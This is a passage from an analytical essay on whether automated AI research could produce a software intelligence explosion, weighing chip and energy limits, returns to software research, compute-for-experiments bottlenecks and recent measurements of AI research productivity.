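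Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, also identify skilled people as the main constraint. They conclude that manufacturing capacity is unlikely to allow more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. That ceiling is roughly a million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform in a year, so it rules out only the most extreme growth forecasts. Cheap skilled labour from AI could raise it further.

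This reply is convincing for the long run, but it assumes robots with a specialist's manual skill as well as AI with a specialist's knowledge. For now, robots in fabs are most useful for transport, with vehicles on overhead rails carrying wafers between tools. Building a fab would take few robots if they were capable enough. A large fab takes 15,000 to 20,000 people about a year to build. If one robot could do the work of six people, about 3,000 robots would be enough. At $100,000 each, they would cost around $300 million, or about 1% of the cost of a $25 billion fab. We still lack robots that can do the work and the tools to put in the building.

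There is very little engineering analysis of how fast the slow links could grow. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* reports finding only one public example that works through such a problem with explicit assumptions about AI. That example is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. A similar study of EUV mirrors would be more useful for forecasting chip production than another average across manufacturing.

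Shortages of raw materials are less likely to limit production of chips than of robots and power plants, which need far more material. A new mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped economic output, because people have found substitutes and new deposits. Companies could also open several mines at once if they planned far enough ahead. But past economies never doubled in a year, so they had more time to adjust.

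Energy could also start to limit growth at about one doubling a year. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy needed to make them, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. An economy running only on such panels therefore couldn't double every year and still have energy for anything else. This limit would matter little while robots used a small share of the world's energy, but a great deal once they used most of it.

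Permits depend on governments more than on technology. Forethought thinks a boom driven by chip production may be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and more permissive rules. But the most advanced fabs and lithography plants are elsewhere, and a company can't simply move the critical suppliers there.

### How far chip production could grow

Forethought uses energy to estimate the upper limit on chip production. In early 2025 it put AI chips' share of the world's electricity at 0.1–0.3%, and thought this could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures by a factor of about 3,000. Multiplying the two gives

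100 × 3,000 = 300,000,

or a little over five orders of magnitude. Solar power in space could add another nine if it captured all the sun's output. These figures assume that each chip uses as much power as today, so better energy efficiency would come on top.

AI has already used up part of the first factor. Patel expected companies to add 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, which equals 0.6–0.9% of the world's average electricity output and is several times the share Forethought started from. The factor of 3,000 is a physical limit, and reaching it would mean covering much of the planet with solar panels.

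Growing 300,000-fold takes about 18 doublings, or 18 years at one doubling a year. If costs halved after every three doublings, the model without lead times would reach that growth in less than six years. Its last three doublings would take 11 days each, but a wafer takes about three months to pass through a fab.

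## Whether better software alone can keep AI improving

Developers that can't buy more chips can still get more out of the ones they have. A more efficient training method lets them train the same model on fewer chips, or a better model on all of them. If a change to the model halves the computation needed to answer a request, the same data centre can answer twice as many requests or run twice as many automated researchers. OpenAI used efficiency gains mostly to offer a cheaper version of GPT-3.5, called GPT-3.5 Turbo, and later to build a more capable successor, GPT-4.

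Better software could keep AI improving while new chip factories are being built. Some researchers think it could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. That would require the number of automated researchers to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

### How fast software has improved

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If the compute needed falls by two thirds, efficiency has tripled. Anson Ho lists several estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of them based on models that companies had already released. Two other studies trained small models for the purpose: Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and Dwarkesh Patel and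 J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. (Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster, not the chip analyst Dylan Patel.)

| Estimate | Based on | Yearly gain in training efficiency (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Released models | 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Released models | 3 times (2 to 40) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Released models | 6 times (2 to 50) |
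| Scher, 2025 | Released models | 20 times (2 to 200) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to large models | 2.1 times |
| Dwarkesh Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.6 times (1.5 to 1.65) |

Ho's own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. This includes post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. The other estimates mostly leave that stage out.

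The ranges are wide because analysts often have to fit a trend to a handful of AI models, since companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. One such trend implied a gain of 30,000 times a year. Some of the statistical models also assume that every lab has equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make progress look up to nine times faster than it is. The experiments avoid these problems, but they use tiny models and leave out post-training. A gain of several times a year seems likely, though nobody can say confidently whether it is closer to 2 or 20.

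The price of using a model has also fallen quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an informal analysis of models with equal performance, in which the amount of text a dollar buys had doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or grown tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware explains only a little of this. If chips gave 32% more performance per dollar each year, better software and lower profit margins would account for the remaining factor of 7.6.

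### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles out

Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If these copies could do all of AI research, each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more of them. But ideas for better software get harder to find, as do ideas for better chips.

The parameter *r* compares the two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. With *S* for software efficiency and *R* for all the research done so far, both starting at 1,

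*S* = *R*^*r*.

To double *S*, researchers have to increase *R* by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. By then, however, there are twice as many automated researchers to do it, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is exactly 1, this factor is 1 and efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is above 1, the factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

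The table shows three doublings, assuming the first takes 30 days. The unit of research is one day of work by the original group of automated researchers.

| Doubling | Size of research force | Work needed, *r* = 1.2 | Time, *r* = 1.2 | Work needed, *r* = 0.7 | Time, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 30 | 30 days | 30 | 30 days |
| Second | 2 | 53 | 27 days | 81 | 40 days |
| Third | 4 | 95 | 24 days | 217 | 54 days |

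Software becomes eight times as efficient in about 80 days in one case and about 125 days in the other, and the gap then widens quickly. With an *r* of 1.2, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within about nine months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

Progress can be fast for a while even if it is slowing down. With an *r* of 0.7, efficiency would rise 32-fold in the first ten months. Compute sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying this by Ho's guess of 10-fold for software gives 25-fold annual growth in effective compute. So for about a year, a slowing feedback loop could match today's progress from chips and software combined.

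These times depend heavily on the 30-day starting point. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and abundant automated researchers might cut that doubling time to a month or two.

Training a new model takes about three months, which is also longer than any doubling time in the table. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and still leave a factor of ten for a better model. But training would have to keep getting shorter. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become truly explosive unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero.

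### Where the estimate of 1.2 comes from

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *r* exceeds 1 is 58%.

The evidence behind such estimates comes mostly from Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in research effort in five areas of computing:

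| Area | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |

The estimates cover only five areas, none of which is language models. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant, but its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, so *r* could be above or below 1. Epoch AI measured research effort in that area by counting researchers, which ignores changes in their skill and in how much compute they had. An unpublished early analysis by Epoch AI suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

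Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They thought *r* might be up to twice as high because better training methods combine with other improvements, such as better post-training and models that produce text faster. New abilities, which efficiency measures largely miss, might double it again. Applying both adjustments in full to image recognition would give 5.6, but they settled on a range of 1 to 4. They then halved this to 0.5 to 2, because researchers' compute was growing when they made the historical gains, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have a fixed amount.

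More recent evidence is mixed. Ho points out that some estimates of *r* assume software efficiency grows only 3-fold a year. If it grows 10-fold instead, and research effort has grown as assumed, *r* is 2.1 times as high (log 10 / log 3). But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that counting compute for experiments as an input to research cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below 1.

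### How much better software could get

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. Forethought estimates that training could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, using human learning as a reference point. It estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. A future model of roughly human ability might take 10²⁹ operations to train, which would make human learning about five orders of magnitude more efficient.

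Learning could also become more efficient than it is in people. Humans spend little of their time on focused study, and their brains evolved within biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden estimate that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 OOMs, bringing their total to 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12.

Both parts are rough. The estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs comes largely from people's guesses, and in an online discussion of the report, one of its authors agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than in its simulations. The five OOMs assume that training the first model to match human researchers takes 10²⁹ operations, which would occupy every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 for about a month at full speed. If 10²⁷ operations were enough, the gap to human learning would be three OOMs, and the total would be 7 to 13.

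Even seven orders of magnitude of software progress would match what physical compute would add in 18 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Software is therefore unlikely to run out of room for improvement early on, but diminishing returns could stop progress much sooner.

### Gains that depended on growing compute

Estimates of *r* mostly credit past gains to researchers, but training compute was also growing rapidly. To investigate how much this mattered, Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped modern components for older ones, one at a time. Most modern components less than doubled efficiency. The individual gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer itself, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an earlier design, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold.

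They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage increased with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of a leading 2023 model gave the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
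| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes studied | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both produce larger gains as the amount of computation grows. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by modern standards, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

This can make old inventions look like continuing progress. In the extrapolation, modern Transformers gain 63% a year on LSTMs while training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The advantage is therefore roughly proportional to

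*C*^0.35,

where *C* is training compute, so tenfold more compute makes the same design 2.2 times as advantageous. Compared with an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM, the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage and makes no progress at all. If training compute stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too.

Another invention as good as the Transformer could still improve efficiency hundreds of times over with existing chips alone. But such inventions are rare, and researchers may overlook them if they bring little benefit in small experiments. Without the Transformer, the remaining efficiency gain is 9.5-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year if all of it came between 2017 and 2023.

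The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, starting from models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The total also leaves out better data and post-training. Ho notes that models have recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent inventions don't explain well.

Still, this is a serious problem for the feedback argument. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute were constant. This would halve *r*, and the essay says it "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". If *r* fell from 1.2 to 0.6, each doubling would take 59% longer than the last. The figure of 1.2 may already include part of this effect, since Eth and Davidson lowered their range to account for fixed compute.

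Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out. Ho estimates about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

### Gains that came from better data

Much of the progress may have come from training data rather than algorithms, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on loosely filtered web pages. They now select and process their data carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use models to generate more examples.

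Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, and newer methods improved it 3.7-fold. Using both improved it about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap. These results cast some doubt on the argument that *r* should be raised because separate improvements multiply, although neither study tested the kinds of improvements Eth and Davidson had in mind.

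Filtering training text may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text. Filtering is also limited by the text available to select from, and most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages.

Some other gains from data depend on larger models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. This kind of imitation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but doesn't by itself create new ones.

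If data drove most of the progress, automated researchers might run out of good training data. Experts can't write examples of work that no human can do. Today's models also learn existing research methods from many tutorials and programs, which new methods would lack. AI would have to produce such data itself, for example by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers it can check.

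Forethought expects this to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, because each doubling can still be shorter than the last even if every doubling takes 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would. That is correct as long as the factor stays constant. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling is only 11% shorter than the one before, so the acceleration would disappear if the factor grew by 12% per doubling. Good data could well become that much harder to produce as AI moves further beyond human experts. But Ryan Greenblatt has observed that much past work on data consisted of trying different datasets and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do very quickly.

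### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that the focus on research is a mistake because AI will speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

Output per hour of work in the United States rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private and public research together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more machines, buildings and other equipment. The economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Automating all labour would raise output far more than automating research alone, and businesses could reinvest the extra output in more capital.

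Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI would automate research first. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. They argue that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could do most other jobs too. For AI research, they expect a shortage of compute for experiments to halt a software-only feedback loop. AI could speed up the supply of chips, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry and probably well beyond.

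Erdil and Barnett consider the possibility that their growth figures understate the effect of research, because other companies copy much of what it produces. They calculate that even if research caused all the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain, a given percentage increase in research spending would raise output about as much as the same increase in capital, and half as much as the same increase in labour.

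A harder problem for their argument is that these averages come from a period when research labour grew slowly, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if one field suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers. Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers and involves no tissue samples or toxic chemicals. AI could plausibly automate this research well before most physical work.

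Broad automation could still do more for compute in the long run. AI that did ordinary jobs would bring in the money to pay for chips, and capable robots could build the fabs. But capital takes time to accumulate, and new fabs take especially long. In the first year or two after AI took over research, better software could raise effective compute much faster than new fabs could.

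## Whether software research itself runs short of compute

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train one model with it and another without it, which takes chips. If a developer had a million automated researchers but no extra chips, the researchers would have to run on some of the chips its human staff use today and share the rest for experiments. Beyond some point, adding researchers would only lengthen the queue. Because ideas get harder to find, each new improvement would take more experiments than the last, so progress would slow.

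Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, treats compute bottlenecks as the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. The strength of the objection depends on the extent to which better thinking can replace experiments.

### How fixed compute limits the pace of research

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. If *C* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the pace of software progress, then

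*Y* = (*aC*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here *a* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is

σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and labour can only do so much. To see why, measure everything relative to today, so that *C*, *L* and *Y* all start at 1. As *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

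*Y* = (*aC*^ρ)^(1/ρ) = *a*^(1/ρ) × *C*.

With *a* at 0.5, ρ at −0.5 and no additional compute, research could never go more than 4 times as fast as today, however many researchers there were. The table shows the pace of research for other values of ρ, with *a* and compute unchanged.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
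| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Epoch AI made the objection using Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If that figure held for AI research, it would cap the pace at 5 times today's. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

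The cap is just as sensitive to *a*, which gets much less attention. At a ρ of −0.2, the cap is about 410 if *a* is 0.3, 32 if *a* is 0.5 and 6 if *a* is 0.7. At today's quantities, *a* is the percentage by which research would speed up if a lab got 1% more compute. If labs divide their budgets efficiently, it equals compute's share of research spending. A lab that spends most of its research budget on compute for experiments would therefore gain less from abundant labour.

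### What labs' hiring and chip use suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a lab that wants the most research for its money should use more compute per researcher. How much more depends on σ:

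ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab doubles its compute per researcher when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1 and leaves it unchanged when σ is 0. In the data, compute per researcher rose so steeply that the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, the same halving would lead a lab to use six times as much compute per researcher, and labour and compute would be easy substitutes.

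Whitfill and Wu then tried a different input. As models get larger, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So they replaced compute with the number of frontier experiments a lab can run:

*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute.

Training compute is what the lab uses to train its main models, and *x* is how many times smaller an experiment can be than a full training run while still teaching researchers enough. If experiments a thousandth the size are enough, *x* is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing.

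The results differ because computation got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size rose faster than wages. Labs kept shifting their spending towards compute, which means they were substituting it for labour if the relevant price is that of computation, or paying more for something they couldn't do without if it is that of a frontier experiment.

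| Data used | Elasticity with compute as input | Elasticity with frontier experiments as input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the last row, unlike the others, the elasticity of 0.89 makes labour and compute complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test. The elasticity is close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance, and it implies a high cap of roughly 300 times today's pace when *a* is 0.5. But it means that the case for easy substitution depends on how one measures the price of compute.

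The frontier-experiment estimate has a more basic problem. Labs rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, as an explanatory variable and, divided by three, as part of the quantity to be explained. That almost guarantees a close fit, and the equation does account for 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

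The estimate of 2.58 isn't much more reliable. Labs had other reasons to buy more chips per researcher, such as a surge in investment, and the method would count those extra purchases as substitution. The answer depends almost entirely on whether small experiments are enough, and the study is more useful for identifying that question than for settling it.

### Whether experiments get cheaper as software improves

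One of Davidson's replies is that the real input to research is experiments, not compute, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. The numbers of researchers and experiments would then both increase, and neither would limit the other.

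This reply fails if experiments are useful only when run on models close to the frontier. A lab that uses its software gains to train a better model would then need to experiment on better models too, so the number of useful experiments it can run would stay the same.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *A* be software efficiency, and suppose that each doubling of *A* multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^*s*. If experiments get the full benefit of better software, *s* is 1. If they always have to be near the frontier, *s* is 0. When ρ is negative, experiments eventually limit the pace of research, which then grows only in proportion to *A*^*s*. Progress can keep accelerating only if

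*r* × *s* > 1,

where *r* again measures the returns to software research, before any allowance for fixed compute. With an *r* of 2, *s* would have to be above one half. In the long run ρ drops out of the condition altogether, and only affects how soon the shortage of experiments begins to matter.

No one has measured *s* directly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past gains grew with scale, which suggests a low value, because small experiments would have understated those gains. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that over the previous ten years the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress didn't slow.

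That argument is weaker for individual labs. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* pointed out that a lab that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still put half its training compute into 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full run. So the number of near-frontier experiments per lab may have stayed constant while progress continued, and those experiments could still be essential. Davidson thought labs had scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he wasn't confident.

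A lab could also stop trying to build more capable models for a while and use its software gains to reduce the compute needed for models of the same ability. The compute needed for its experiments would fall at the same rate, which would keep *s* near 1. The lab would at first get more automated researchers of the same quality rather than smarter ones.

### Doubts about borrowed elasticities

Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that figures from other industries apply to software research. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is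 plentiful. Automated researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust an elasticity of 0.7, but they don't show that the true figure is higher. Davidson's more direct point is that the manufacturing estimates measure the effect of employing more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. That alone would exceed the cap of 5 implied by the manufacturing estimates. The sample is small and the answers are guesses, but the respondents know this range of ability well.

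A reader in the forum discussion raised another problem with the formula. It treats labour and compute symmetrically, so unlimited compute with a fixed number of researchers should also hit a cap. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years, and research labour by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the scarce input long ago, and labs should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Davidson accepted that this makes a ρ below −0.2 hard to defend when the input is plain compute. The objection is weaker when the input is frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown in the same way.

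The same reader imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but a staff of aliens who think ten times more slowly, the best of them no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI. It would then be an odd coincidence if the benefits of faster and better thinking ran out at exactly the level of today's staff. Davidson answered that a believer in the compute limit could accept the coincidence, since researchers already ask for more compute and the aliens presumably wouldn't. But Davidson still found the limit implausible in that case, because even slow thinkers could use extra chips for automated searches.

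### Better experiments and other routes

Abundant labour could also make each experiment more informative. Researchers could design tests more carefully, stop failing runs early and make the code more efficient at every level. Davidson argues that manufacturing offers few such options, and that a cap below 10 is therefore implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The resulting best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. Davidson infers this range from an intuition about the cap, so it isn't independent evidence that the cap is high.

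Some routes to better AI may need few large experiments. Examples are better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and training data that models generate and check. Davidson calls this a "strongest link" view, because only one of the routes has to work. It is a fair criticism of a formula that includes only one kind of research. But each route has diminishing returns, and one that needs little compute may not improve AI very much.

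Ryan Greenblatt gives an extreme example in which enough AI researchers do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads. As Davidson says, this shows only that labour can replace compute in principle. AI researchers also run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would take vastly more of them than the experiment itself would.

Time can limit research even when compute does not. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the last, a lab can run only 52 rounds a year, however many researchers it has. Running experiments in parallel lets it learn more from each round but doesn't add rounds. Davidson raised this problem in the forum discussion and expects it to apply somewhat, though not enough to rule out a tenfold acceleration.

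Overall, Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute limits. Such an explosion would increase effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Anson Ho's estimate of 15% for similar progress falls within that range.

Suppose that software efficiency would double in six months at today's pace and that *r* is 2. For efficiency to rise by five orders of magnitude in a year, as the definition requires, research would have to average about 380 times today's speed. That is impossible at a ρ of −0.2, which limits research to 32 times today's speed. A ρ of −0.1 would allow it, but only with more than six billion times today's labour. An explosion on this scale therefore requires a ρ very close to zero, a higher *r* or experiments that need much less compute.

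Davidson also thinks it matters little whether ρ is −0.2 or 0 until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The difference seems to matter sooner in the table, where 1,000 times the labour already gives 10 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0. But even a capped pace could be very fast by present standards. In the same example, research at today's pace would make software 3.3 times as efficient within a year. At 4 times that pace, software would become 19 times as efficient, and at 32 times that pace, about 760 times as efficient.

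### A direct test of how models choose experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute good judgement can save in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist manipulation. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

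Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This means it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40 hours. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

This is the best available support for the claim that better thinking can replace experiments. It isn't an estimate of the elasticity, which would require varying labour and compute separately. It fits more naturally into the formula as a multiplier on compute. If judgement makes every experiment *m* times as productive, the cap becomes

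*a*^(1/ρ) × *m* × *C*,

so it rises as researchers get better, even though the stock of chips stays fixed. If *m* kept doubling every three months, the cap would rise 16-fold in a year. The confidence interval for the doubling time, 1.7 to 5 months, gives a range of about 5-fold to 130-fold.

It is doubtful that this could continue, because the quality of the models' final results relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Models are reaching an expert's result much sooner, but they are not surpassing it by a correspondingly larger margin.

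One part of the study comes closer to trading labour for compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think much longer between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement, and the total cost per run rose by 53%. Very roughly, the study's figures imply that $140 of extra thinking took the place of 15 more hours on an H100, which would cost about $38. This would be a poor trade for a lab that can rent more chips. Extra thinking makes more sense when the next experiment has to wait for the last one, because extra chips don't shorten that wait.

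A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the runs. The models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. Most uncertain ideas therefore still need a test, though on the current trend the models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

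Models also waste some compute through poor experimental habits. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result and rarely abandoned an idea halfway through.

The tasks reveal little about frontier-scale research. They run on a single chip, and researchers can score a result in minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a fundamentally new component, but none of the human submissions did either.

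The study also leaves out the choice of what to work on, and a poor choice can waste a whole programme of experiments. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a good idea that nobody else had could score poorly.

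### What research inside OpenAI shows

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code.

These figures measure labour, not how much faster research goes on the same chips. But some of the tasks can save compute. An agent that notices a failing training run at night saves the compute the run would have wasted. Better inference code would free chips directly, but agents still fail at that task three times out of four.

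Agents also use compute themselves. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour, $2,400 would rent 40 H100s for a full day. List prices include a profit margin, so the real number of chips is smaller, but it is no longer negligible compared with what a researcher might use for experiments.

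OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that researchers were running more experiments. It cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but available compute had grown too. The increase therefore can't show whether agents are replacing compute or helping researchers use more of it.

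In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combine several kinds of evidence to estimate a rough threshold for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score of general AI ability, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising.

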